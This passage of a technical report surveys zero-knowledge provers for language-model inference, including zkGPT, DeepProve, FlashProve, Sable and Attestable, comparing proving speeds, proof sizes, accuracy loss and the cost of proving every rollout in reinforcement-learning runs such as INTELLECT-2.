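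Qu and colleagues also reduced the work of matrix folding. Their prover skips the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two. Quantized entries take few distinct values, so the prover can compute their products with a field element in advance and then mostly add. Field additions are several times faster than multiplications, so Qu and colleagues estimate that folding takes almost ten times less work.

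In their abstract, Qu and colleagues report speedups of 185 times over ZKML and 279 times over a system by Hao and colleagues. Hao's code wasn't public, so instead of running it they added up the timings in Hao's paper. Hao's system and a faster successor by Lu and colleagues also require the prover and verifier to exchange data live. A single GPT-2 inference takes 6.85 GB of communication in Hao's system and 2.24 GB in Lu's, while zkGPT's proof is 101 kB. With 4,096 rollouts per training step, Lu's figure would add up to about 9 TB per step.

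The comparison between zkGPT and zkLLM is less clear. Qu and colleagues list 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on GPT-2 and argue that zkGPT would probably be faster on equal hardware, because an A100 has 30 times the computing power of their CPU. But that power comes from circuits for low-precision matrix products, which are of little use for arithmetic in a large field, so the A100's advantage here was probably much smaller.

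### Proving complete answers

Lagrange, the company behind DeepProve, wanted to prove every token of an answer. It says DeepProve could at first prove only 10 tokens from GPT-2 and later 1,024 on the same hardware. DeepProve was then extended to Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Gailly and colleagues report proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with verification taking 1 to 3.7 seconds. They reached 1,855 tokens per minute by dividing the work among several machines.

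DeepProve is reportedly 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems. The upper figure roughly matches a comparison that counts each 21.8-second zkGPT proof as one token, or 2.75 tokens per minute. That comparison is reasonable if zkGPT needs a new proof for every token. But zkLLM's time for OPT-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2, works out at 1,663 tokens per minute on one A100, nearly ten times DeepProve's rate without distribution. However, DeepProve covers more of the generation process and may have run on weaker hardware.

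Benno and colleagues found that an open-source version of DeepProve did not prove that the model looked up the correct list of numbers for each token in its table. Without that proof, a worker might be able to run the model on a different prompt than the one it received.

In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to make such systems easier to extend. They wrote separate non-interactive proofs for the basic operations and combined them into proofs of complete models, so a new architecture built from the same operations needs no new protocol. They report smaller proofs and verification that takes less computation, with proving speed competitive with that of the interactive systems.

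### Timings and token counts

The table below gives one measured case for each system, leaving out all projections. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Computation covered | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | nanoGPT (0.25M parameters) | – | – | 237 s, plus 404 s for keys | 0.34 s | – |
| ZKML | GPT-2 | – | CPU, 32 threads | 4,026 s | 12.1 s | 7.8 kB |
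| NanoZK | One layer of width 128 | – | One CPU | 94 s | 1.7 s | 5.7 kB |
| ZK-DeepSeek | One matrix product | 24 | Desktop CPU | 204,138 s | 0.32 s | 32–36 kB |
| Jolt Atlas | GPT-2 | – | MacBook (M3) | 38 s | – | – |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B, forward pass | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 s, plus 986 s for weights | 3.95 s | 188 kB |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Probably 32 | CPU, 32 threads | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 kB |
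| DeepProve | GPT-2, all generated tokens | – | – | 0.34 s per token | 1–3.7 s | – |

The missing token counts greatly affect the proving time per token. Jolt Atlas's 38 seconds would be a poor result for a single token, but for 1,024 tokens, the longest text GPT-2 accepts, it would be about 0.04 seconds per token.

Qu and colleagues don't state the text length for zkGPT, but their analysis of softmax uses rows of 32 scores, which implies texts of 32 tokens. Proving would then take 0.68 seconds per token, compared with 0.036 seconds for zkLLM on OPT-125M, although the two systems look almost equally fast in their own comparison.

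Much of this difference probably comes from the length of the text. OPT-125M and GPT-2 both have 12 layers of width 768. If zkLLM's 15.8 seconds for GPT-2 were also for 32 tokens, a text 64 times as long took less than five times as long to prove. Some work, such as folding the weight matrices, is the same for any length, and short texts leave much of a GPU idle. Scaling up a short benchmark in proportion to the length of a rollout can therefore greatly overestimate the proving time. For very long texts, it underestimates it, because the number of attention scores grows faster than the length of the text.

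## How fast are the newest provers?

zkLLM proved about 2.5 tokens per second for Llama 2 13B. Three systems from August to November 2026 prove roughly 25 to 110 tokens per second on one GPU, for models of 30 billion parameters or more. They are FlashProve from Anthropic, Sable from the company MoonMath.ai, where Solberg works, and a prover from the start-up Attestable. The speeds can't be compared directly because the proofs cover different things. FlashProve's speed, for example, counts every token that the prover processes, but by default it checks the choice of only one token in 1,024.

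### A 400-billion-parameter model on one GPU

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking whether AI developers comply with limits on the pace of development. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) lists four uses, none of which is reinforcement learning: confirming that hardware is serving a model, detecting tampered servers, tracing where a text came from, and enforcing that only approved models are in use.

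The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Each token uses about 17 billion of them, and the prover's work depends mainly on those. The prover works on an integer model made from a 4-bit version of the weights. These weights take up about 200 GB, too much for an 80 GB H100, so the prover keeps them in the host computer's memory and moves them to the GPU in layer-sized pieces. It needs about 290 GB of host memory. It processes finished texts in batches, as in prefill.

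Each text, or window, can have at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. Razzaq gives these speeds for one H100 with 24 CPU cores:

| Windows per batch | Tokens per second | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.2 | 221–226 s |
| 64 | 123.3 | about 530 s |

The largest batch does not run reliably on 80 GB cards. Proving a batch takes roughly a fixed 50 seconds plus 7 or 8 seconds per window, so proving a single text is inefficient. An inference worker with hundreds of rollouts could easily fill its batches, but a 2,000-token answer would not fit in a window.

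Before proving anything, the prover has to commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, a limit that exists because the commitment hides the weights. In reinforcement learning, the weights would change long before the prover reached that limit, so the commitment time matters more. If that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, committing to a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 3 minutes, compared with the 40 minutes estimated for zkLLM.

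*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The baseline is vLLM, a widely used inference engine, running the same model with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) on eight H100s. Song specifies that this is vLLM's prefill time. Rollouts are mostly decode, which is three to five times slower, so the overhead relative to generating the same number of tokens would be between 14 and 31 times.

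### One checked token per window

FlashProve's default proof covers a forward pass over a whole window but checks only that one token is the most likely continuation. A batch of 24 windows therefore checks 24 tokens in about 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. Checking every token of a 1,000-token answer this way would take up to 1,000 windows, or about 2.6 hours on one H100.

A single token is also weak evidence about which model wrote a text, because similar models often agree on the most likely token. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original at 86% of positions, so checking one random position would usually fail to tell them apart.

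According to Solberg, FlashProve has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, using a looser criterion than requiring each token to be the model's most likely one. That requirement would reject nearly every long reply from an ordinary engine, because the most likely token differs between FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The first mismatch would typically come within 10 to 15 tokens.

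Neither policy is enough for rollouts. Sampled text contains many tokens that were not the most likely, so the strict check would reject honest work. The looser check lets a worker choose among several acceptable tokens. FlashProve doesn't check that a token follows from a seed, and its proof still verifies if a worker cuts an answer short. Judging by Sable, adding these checks would probably increase proving time by only a few percent.

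### What Lean guarantees

A mistake in a proof system can let false proofs pass unnoticed, so FlashProve's developers proved its soundness, completeness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. They also wrote two verifiers. Lean guarantees that the first, written in Lean, accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. Because it is slow, they use the second, written in C++, for routine checks. Both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof.

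Errors are still possible because, as Pogorelec reports, the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

The prover has no formal guarantee, but this doesn't affect soundness, because a sound verifier rejects false claims from any prover. A bug in the prover could make an honest proof fail or leak information about the weights. In an open reinforcement-learning run, every worker already has the weights, so only the failed proofs would matter.

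Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds with 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds with one, so extra threads hardly help.

### Proving longer texts with Sable

Sable handles smaller models than FlashProve but much longer texts. Its proofs cover every generated token, the sampling and the stopping rule. Solberg tested it on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation and server GPU with 96 GB of memory. The models were Qwen2.5-32B, the similar Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token.

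| Model | Texts × tokens | Proving time | Tokens per second | Overhead | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 4,096 | 92.5 s | 44 | 50 | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 65 | 45 | 239 MiB | 27 s |
| | 1 × 16,384 | 398 s | 41 | 41 | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 × 4,096 | 122 s | 34 | 53 | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| | 4 × 4,096 | 486 s | 34 | 68 | 298 MiB | 36 s |
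| | 1 × 16,384 | 669 s | 25 | 50 | 477 MiB | 56 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 × 4,096 | 85 s | 48 | 17 | 106 MiB | 20 s |
| | 4 × 4,096 | 182 s | 90 | 17 | 153 MiB | 23 s |
| | 1 × 16,384 | 266 s | 62 | 21 | 220 MiB | 30 s |

The overhead is relative to Solberg's own inference engine for the integer model. For Qwen2.5-32B, proving four texts took only 2.74 times as long as proving one because they share the work on the weights and lookup tables.

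Qwen3-32B takes longer mainly because it has 64 attention heads per layer instead of 40. Its proof times for four texts ranged from 462 to 512 seconds, and Solberg didn't find out why they varied.

The times exclude the commitment to the weights and about 24 minutes of compilation on each new machine. The first proof after the program starts takes 103 seconds for one text, instead of 92.5.

### Two passes and a final reconstruction

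For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable's prover commits to about 640 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they would take up 2.6 TB, far more than the GPU's 96 GB or the host's 214 GB.

The prover can't finish one layer's proof before starting the next because the random challenges depend on the commitments for all layers. It therefore makes two passes. In the first, it runs the model forwards, commits to each layer's values and discards most of them. In the second, it works backwards from the output, recomputes each layer's values from its stored input and runs the sumchecks. It then reconstructs the values once more to reveal the positions that the verifier inspects. In profiles of 8-layer proofs for one 4,096-token text, the first pass took 0.26 seconds per layer, the second 1.01 and the final steps 0.30.

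Nearly all layers have the same structure, so the prover records the sequence of GPU operations for one and replays it for the others. Replaying saves the time the CPU would spend launching each operation, and during development it cut the proving time for one 4,096-token text from 133 to 106 seconds. It makes little difference for long texts, where the GPU is busy almost all the time.

For Qwen2.5-32B, the prover used between 37 and 72 GiB of GPU memory and between 101 and 175 GiB of host memory. A text of 32,768 tokens didn't fit in the GPU's memory, and neither did eight texts of 4,096 tokens each. Rollouts much longer than 16,384 tokens would therefore need a larger GPU or a different prover.

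### Overhead depends on the baseline

Sable's overhead of 50 for a single text is 92.5 seconds divided by the 1.86 seconds Solberg's engine takes to process the prompt and generate 16 tokens. SGLang, another widely used engine, does the same work in about 1.06 seconds using FP8, and measured against that time the overhead is about 90.

Both times are for a prompt of about 4,080 tokens and an answer of only 16, while a typical rollout has a short prompt and a long answer. Sable proves 65 tokens per second in batches of four texts. In batches of 32, Solberg's engine generates 428 tokens per second and SGLang generates 542, so proving takes about 7 times as long as generation with Solberg's engine and 8 times as long with SGLang. Larger generation batches would make generation faster and raise these ratios.

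A low overhead can also come from a slow engine. Qwen3-30B-A3B has an overhead of 17 for one text, but Solberg's engine takes 201 milliseconds per token to run it, five times as long as for Qwen3-32B. Compared with prefill alone, its overhead is 41.

### Large proofs and slow verification

Sable's proofs for one 4,096-token text were originally 360 MiB, and Solberg reduced them to 134.8 MiB, mainly by packing the committed values into fewer columns. The verifier inspects every column at 153 random places, so fewer columns mean less data to send. The values at those places still make up 76 MiB of the proof.

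Verification is slow partly because much of the verifier is in Python. The compiled parts took only 1.3 of the 18.8 seconds, and Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds.

Sable has no machine-checked soundness proof. Its tests corrupt each message of a small proof in turn and check that the verifier rejects the result. Other tests use forgeries aimed at particular rules, such as numbers that wrap around the prime modulus. These tests find mistakes that someone thought to look for, so they give less assurance than FlashProve's Lean proofs.

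### How much accuracy does the integer model lose?

A worker has to generate rollouts with the integer model, so any loss of accuracy affects the training data. Solberg compared each integer model with its BF16 original and an ordinary FP8 version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Version | Increase in perplexity | Same top token as BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
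|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Integer | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Integer | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | 0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | Integer | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

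The integer models lose a modest 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on the two tests, but this is clearly more than FP8 loses, so using 8 bits can't be the whole explanation. Sable's integer model rounds to 8 bits at more steps, including queries and keys, and restricts its scaling factors to powers of two.

Some of the loss can be avoided without making proofs slower. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and Sable's exponential table limits their combined precision. Solberg's first version gave all the spare range to the keys, whose values then used only about 2 of their 8 bits in most Qwen3 layers. Choosing a better balance between queries and keys for each group of heads cut the increase in perplexity from 8.6% to 6.6% for Qwen3-32B and from 4.1% to 1.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points, respectively.

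The remaining gap has different causes in different models. Using 12-bit queries and keys eliminated it in Qwen3-30B-A3B but removed only 21% of it in Qwen3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, storing the input to each layer's last matrix product in 9 bits instead of 8 removed 46%. The 9-bit version would work with Sable's existing checks, but Solberg didn't adopt it because it lowered the GSM8K score in an earlier test.

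A model can change in ways that matter for training but don't show up in its test scores. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B sometimes starts an answer by thinking aloud instead of solving the problem directly. The BF16 model did this in 92 of 1,319 answers and the integer model in 527, or 40%. A trainer using the integer model would reward and penalise a style of answer that the BF16 policy seldom produces. Conventional quantization can have a similar effect. Another 8-bit version did it in 324 answers, though the FP8 version did it in only 43. Solberg used prompts without the usual chat format, so the difference might be smaller in a real training run.

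### Attestable's alpha results

Attestable announced its prover in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which examines the company's launch and technical posts, the prover runs on one H100. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, it proves 53 tokens per second on a text of 16,384 tokens and 77 per second on four texts of 4,096 tokens each. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB and take 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to check.

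Attestable doesn't publish proving times, but these speeds imply about 310 seconds for the long text and 210 for the four shorter ones. Sable takes 398 and 253 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of about the same size. Attestable's prover would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as Sable's, but its proofs would be more than 40 times smaller and at least 60 times faster to check.

The company also says it proves the non-linear operations in floating point and uses 8-bit integers only for matrix products. If so, its model might stay closer to the original than Sable's does, though noze gives no accuracy measurements.

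Attestable calls its figures alpha results and has released nothing that would let outsiders reproduce them. Its technical post omits the proof system, the field and the amount of memory the prover needs. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take around $2^{100}$ steps, but gives no soundness analysis and doesn't state how many positions the verifier inspects. Inspecting fewer positions can make a hash-based system's proofs smaller and faster, but it reduces security. By contrast, the code for FlashProve and Sable is public.

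### Picoseconds per parameter and token

To compare provers across models and text lengths, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens:

$$\frac{92.5 \text{ s}}{32.5 \times 10^9 \times 4{,}096} \approx 0.69 \times 10^{-12} \text{ s}$$

Sable's proving time for one 4,096-token text from Qwen2.5-32B is thus 0.69 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. Ordinary inference uses about one multiplication per parameter for each token, so this is roughly the proving time per multiplication. For a mixture-of-experts model, Solberg counts only the parameters that each token uses.

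The table adds values for Attestable and Qwen3-32B, calculated in the same way:

| System and model | GPU | Tokens per text | Picoseconds | Hides weights | Choice of tokens checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | A100 | 2,048 | 30.2 | Yes | None |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 1,024 | 0.56 | Yes | One per window by default |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096–16,384 | 0.48–0.75 | No | All generated tokens |
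| Sable, Qwen3-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096–16,384 | about 0.9–1.2 | No | All generated tokens |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096–16,384 | 3.4–6.3 | No | All generated tokens |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 4,096–16,384 | about 0.4–0.6 | Not documented | Not documented |

By this measure, Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B are 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM's. Some of the gain comes from newer hardware, since the RTX PRO 6000 has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the A100 and runs them at a higher clock speed. Adjusting only for the number of cores leaves a speedup of about 11 to 18 times. Hardware probably matters less in the comparison with FlashProve, because the RTX PRO 6000 is about equal to an H100 for this kind of work in Solberg's cost model.

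The comparison favours Sable because zkLLM and FlashProve do extra work to hide the weights and Sable doesn't. Solberg hasn't built a version of Sable that hides them, so nobody knows how much slower it would be. An open reinforcement-learning run wouldn't need this work, and FlashProve might be faster without it.

The number of tokens a proof checks affects how useful the proof is much more than it affects the proving time. Even a proof that checks one token must cover the whole forward pass, which takes most of the proving time. FlashProve's 0.56 picoseconds is therefore a reasonable measure of how fast it proves a forward pass, but not of the time needed to verify a sampled rollout.

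FlashProve also benefits from its short texts. In Sable, exponentials in the attention step account for 21% of all lookups at 4,096 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, each token would need about a quarter as many of these exponentials, which would reduce total lookups per token by about 16%.

Dividing by the number of parameters is misleading because much of the proving time goes to lookups. For each token, Sable makes about one lookup per 1,200 parameters used in Qwen2.5-32B, but one per 290 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with narrower layers that uses few experts per token. The prover must also handle the commitment to all 30.5 billion of Qwen3-30B-A3B's weights. As a result, proving a single 4,096-token text takes up to nine times longer per parameter used for Qwen3-30B-A3B than for Qwen2.5-32B, even though the whole proof takes slightly less time. Counting all parameters, rather than only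 those a token uses, would reduce Qwen3-30B-A3B's figure to between 0.36 and 0.68 picoseconds, and FlashProve's to 0.02.

These figures exclude the time to commit to the weights, which a trainer would have to repeat after every update. For a step with 4,096 rollouts, as in INTELLECT-2, proving one full window per rollout would take about 10.6 hours on one H100, and committing to the updated weights would add about 6%.

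## What would it cost to prove every token that reinforcement learning generates?

Proving every rollout of a run like INTELLECT-2 with Sable would take about ten times as much GPU time as generating the rollouts and cost around $300 per training step. Both figures are estimates based on the answer lengths requested during training and Sable's measured speed. The ratio of proving time to generation time can be much higher or lower for other workloads, depending on how long the texts are, how much of each text the policy wrote, and how fast the inference engine is.

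### How many tokens does a run generate?

The number of tokens that a prover has to process over a whole run is roughly

$$N = S \times B \times G \times (P + L + O)$$

where $S$ is the number of steps, $B$ the number of tasks per step and $G$ the number of answers per task. $P$, $L$ and $O$ are the average numbers of tokens in the prompt, in the policy's own writing and in the outputs of tools. The prover needs all three because it runs the model over the whole text. Solberg found that proving time depends on the total length and hardly at all on how much of the text the model generated.

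INTELLECT-2 generated 16 answers to each of 256 tasks per step. In the main experiment, Jaghouar and colleagues gave each prompt a target length between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens. The targets averaged 6,000 tokens, so answers that met them would total about 24.6 million tokens per step. In a second experiment, the targets averaged 2,500 tokens, which would total about 10.2 million per step. The policy hadn't learned to keep to its targets by the end of training, so the true numbers could be quite different.

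The number of steps is also an estimate. The team did several runs over two weeks, and a step of the main run took about 21 minutes, so the main run had at most 960 steps. If it took one week, it had 480 steps and generated about 11.8 billion tokens.

Academic experiments can be much smaller. In *RollVerify*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps with a batch size of 128. Assuming an average of 4,000 tokens per answer, the run generated 256 million tokens if the batch size counts answers, or 4.1 billion if it counts tasks with 16 answers each.

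DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an influential reasoning model from early 2025, is a larger example. DeepSeek reported training it for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, which makes 5.3 million rollouts. The answers grew much longer during training. If the average was 8,000 tokens, the total was about 43 billion tokens.

| Run | Steps | Answers per step | Average length | Generated tokens |
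|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RollVerify*, 4B model | 500 | 128 (or 128 × 16) | 4,000 (assumed) | 0.26 billion (or 4.1 billion) |
| INTELLECT-2, main run | 480 (estimated) | 256 × 16 | 6,000 (requested) | 11.8 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 32 × 16 | 8,000 (assumed) | 43 billion |

The companies with the most capable models rarely publish such figures for their own runs, which may be far larger. A trillion tokens would be about a tenth of what some fairly small models are trained on before reinforcement learning starts. For instance, *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter coding model that was first trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens.

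The formula also leaves out rollouts that the trainer throws away. INTELLECT-2 discarded every group whose answers all got the same score, and kept requesting answers until it had a full batch of useful ones. If the policy solves a task with probability $q$, all 16 answers get the same score with probability

$$q^{16} + (1-q)^{16}$$

This is about 12% for a task the policy solves one time in eight, and 44% for a task it solves one time in twenty. At 44%, the workers must generate 1.8 times as many tokens as the trainer uses.

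### The price of a billion tokens

The table below extrapolates published proving times to a billion tokens. The prices use the public rate of $2.50 an hour that Solberg gives for the RTX PRO 6000.

| System and model | GPU | GPU-hours per billion tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | A100 | 109,000 | – |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,300–6,700 | $11,000–17,000 |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 8,200–11,300 | $21,000–28,000 |
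| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 3,100–5,700 | $8,000–14,000 |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 3,600–5,200 | – |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 2,500 | – |

A Sable proof of one 4,096-token text from Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents, or 4.4 cents per text if the prover handles four together. Proving a 16,384-token text costs 28 cents.

FlashProve appears to need the least compute of any system, but by default it checks the sampling of only one token in each window of 1,024. Checking a billion tokens that way would take a billion windows and about 2.6 million H100-hours. A version that checked every token in a window in a single pass might need little more than 2,500 H100-hours, but nobody has built one.

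At Sable's rates for Qwen2.5-32B, a trillion tokens would take 4.3 to 6.7 million GPU-hours and cost $11 million to $17 million.

### Applying the price to INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which is based on Qwen2.5, so Solberg's timings for Qwen2.5-32B should carry over fairly well.

Texts in this run differ in length, and longer texts take more time per token. Two of Solberg's measurements show how much. Both cover 16,384 tokens, but four texts of 4,096 take 15.4 milliseconds per token and one text of 16,384 takes 24.3. A straight line through these points gives, for a text of $\ell$ tokens,

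$$t(\ell) \approx 12.5 + 0.72 \times \frac{\ell}{1{,}000} \text{ milliseconds per token}$$

With equal numbers of rollouts at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, the average token belongs to a rollout of about 7,300 tokens and takes 17.8 milliseconds to prove. Using the average rollout length of 6,000 would be slightly wrong, because longer rollouts contribute more of the tokens.

For 24.6 million tokens, this comes to about 121 GPU-hours per step, or $300. To keep up with 21-minute steps, the run would need about 350 GPUs dedicated to proving. Over 480 steps, proving would take about 58,000 GPU-hours and cost $146,000.

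Generating the tokens would be much cheaper than proving them. In Solberg's tests, the SGLang engine generated 542 tokens per second with 32 texts at a time. At that speed, a step's rollouts take 12.6 GPU-hours, or about $31. Sable would require workers to run a slightly slower integer model, adding about 3 GPU-hours per step.

### Ten times, two hundred times or less than once

Sable's published overhead of 41 to 50 is for inference that was mostly prefill. Rollouts are mostly decode, which is slower than prefill but takes equally long to prove, so their overhead is lower. The table compares Sable with five baselines, all for Qwen2.5-32B on the same type of GPU. The first two rows use the proof of a single 4,096-token text, and the others use Sable's rate of 65 tokens per second for four such texts.

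| Inference | Time or speed | Proving takes |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang reads 4,096 tokens | 0.46 s | 200 times as long |
| Solberg's engine reads about 4,080 tokens and writes 16 | 1.86 s | 50 times as long |
| SGLang writes 32 texts at once | 542 tokens/s | 8 times as long |
| Solberg's engine writes 32 texts at once | 428 tokens/s | 7 times as long |
| SGLang writes one text at a time | 25 tokens/s | 0.4 times as long |

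In the last row, proving is faster than generation, but that row is for rollouts generated one at a time. Operators run as many in parallel as will fit in memory, because the GPU can use the same weights for many texts at once.

Batches larger than 32 would make generation even faster. SGLang takes 39.5 milliseconds to add one token to one text and 59.0 to add one token to each of 32 texts, so each extra text adds about 0.63 milliseconds. If that increment stays the same in larger batches, SGLang would generate about 810 tokens per second with 64 texts and 1,070 with 128. Sable would then take 12 to 17 times as long as generation.

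These larger batches may not fit on one GPU, because the engine has to store keys and values for every token of every unfinished text. With 16-bit weights, Solberg's GPU had room for about 90,000 tokens, so SGLang could work on only about 19 of the 32 texts at a time. Using 8-bit weights leaves more room, and an operator can also split the model over several GPUs. For a 32-billion-parameter model that writes long answers, a ratio of about 8 to 17 seems realistic.

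The ratio is much lower for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only because Solberg's engine runs this model slowly. The engine generates 131 tokens per second when it handles 32 texts at a time, and Sable proves 90, so proving takes 1.5 times as long as generation. If Qwen3-30B-A3B ran as fast as SGLang runs the dense Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio would be 6. A well-optimised engine should run Qwen3-30B-A3B even faster, because the model uses a tenth as many weights for each token.

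The ratio rises again for agents. Suppose an agent writes 5,000 tokens and reads 25,000 tokens of files, web pages and test results. At SGLang's speeds, writing takes about 9 seconds and reading about 3. The prover has to process all 30,000 tokens, which would take about 17 minutes, or 85 times as long as the inference, if the straight line above still holds at that length. Sable can't yet prove a text this long on a single 96 GB GPU.

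Yao and colleagues put rollouts at 70 to 80% of the total time of a training run. If rollouts take 75%, and proving takes 8 to 17 times as long as generation, the complete run needs 7 to 14 times as much GPU time with proofs as without them. One of their runs, with an 8-billion-parameter model, took 98 GPU-days. With proofs at these ratios, it would take roughly 700 to 1,350 GPU-days.

Proving every token generated in R1-Zero's training would have added about two and a half times the run's original GPU time. Its model uses about 37 billion parameters per token, 2.3 times as many as Llama 4 Maverick. Scaling up FlashProve's proving time by that factor gives about 250,000 H100-hours for 43 billion tokens, ignoring the extra attention work for long texts. DeepSeek reported 101,000 GPU-hours for the whole run. The ratio is this low partly because the run produced only about 120 tokens per second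 per GPU, including the time spent on training. A more efficient run would have a higher ratio, because it would generate the same tokens in less time while the proofs would take just as long.

### A new weight commitment at every step

The trainer needs a new weight commitment each time it sends out new weights. INTELLECT-2 updated its weights eight times per step but sent them to the workers only once, so one commitment per step would have been enough.

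Committing to a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 3 minutes with FlashProve, 40 minutes with zkLLM, and 66 to 76 minutes with zkLLMPoT. The zkLLMPoT estimate uses the 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters that Liang and colleagues measured. FlashProve uses hashes, while the two slower systems use elliptic curves.

Sable's commitment is simpler because it doesn't hide the weights. Anyone who has the weights can recompute it, so the trainer doesn't have to trust a worker's version. Solberg gives no separate time for the commitment, but Sable's cost model, which has a stated accuracy of a factor of two, implies about 7 seconds of GPU time for Qwen2.5-32B. Converting the new weights to integers would take longer, up to 4 minutes.

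None of these commitments would add much to the 121 GPU-hours of proving per step. The slow ones could cause delays, though, because a prover can't finish a proof before the commitment exists. With zkLLM, the trainer would need several GPUs to finish one commitment in the 21 minutes before the next weights are ready.

To open a commitment, provers that use hashes need the encoded weights as well as the short commitment. If each of 350 machines spent 3 minutes encoding the weights after every update, this would add about 17 GPU-hours per step.

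For commitments based on elliptic curves, the trainer could probably avoid most of the work, because few weights change at each step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that about 99% of 16-bit weights stay exactly the same after one update, and at least 98% after eight updates. The trainer computes updates in 32-bit precision, but most are too small to change the rounded 16-bit value. INTELLECT-2 used a tenth of that study's learning rate, so even fewer of its weights should have changed.

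A curve-based commitment is a sum with one term for each weight. The trainer can therefore commit to the differences between the new and old weights and add the result to the old commitment. Unchanged weights add nothing to this sum, so if 2% of the weights change, zkLLM's 40-minute commitment would take about 50 seconds. This works only if the conversion to integers keeps the same scaling constants, because new constants could change nearly every integer.

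The shortcut doesn't work for hash-based commitments. They encode long columns of weights so that changing one entry changes most of the encoded column. With 2% of the weights changed, the prover would have to encode almost every column again.

### Rollouts written by more than one policy

Some trainers update the policy while long rollouts are still unfinished. In a method Yao and colleagues call partial rollout, the engine pauses the unfinished rollouts once enough others are complete, the trainer updates the weights, and the engine then continues the paused rollouts with the new weights. This keeps GPUs from sitting idle until the longest rollouts finish. Yao and colleagues combined this method with a step that cuts off text the new policy would be unlikely to write, which reduced the run of 98 GPU-days to 57.5 with no real loss of accuracy.

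Proofs would reduce this saving. Each proof refers to one set of weights, so a rollout that four policies generated in turn would need four proofs. Each proof would also have to cover all the earlier text, since the policy takes that text as input. For a 16,000-token rollout in four equal parts, the proofs would cover 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. That makes 40,000 tokens, 2.5 times as many as if a single policy had generated the rollout.

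### Sending and checking the proofs

The table shows how much data the trainer would receive for the 24.6 million tokens in one step. It assumes that workers can fill each proof to its measured size and that FlashProve could prove a long rollout in pieces, which it currently can't do. For comparison, the table includes TOPLOC, the fingerprinting method that INTELLECT-2 used. Its fingerprints take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, according to Ong and colleagues, but they are not proofs.

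| System | Size of one proof | Data per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sable, one text of 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 850 GB |
| FlashProve, one window of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 450 GB |
| Sable, four texts of 4,096 tokens | 239 MiB | 380 GB |
| Attestable, 16,384 tokens | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 7–12 GB |
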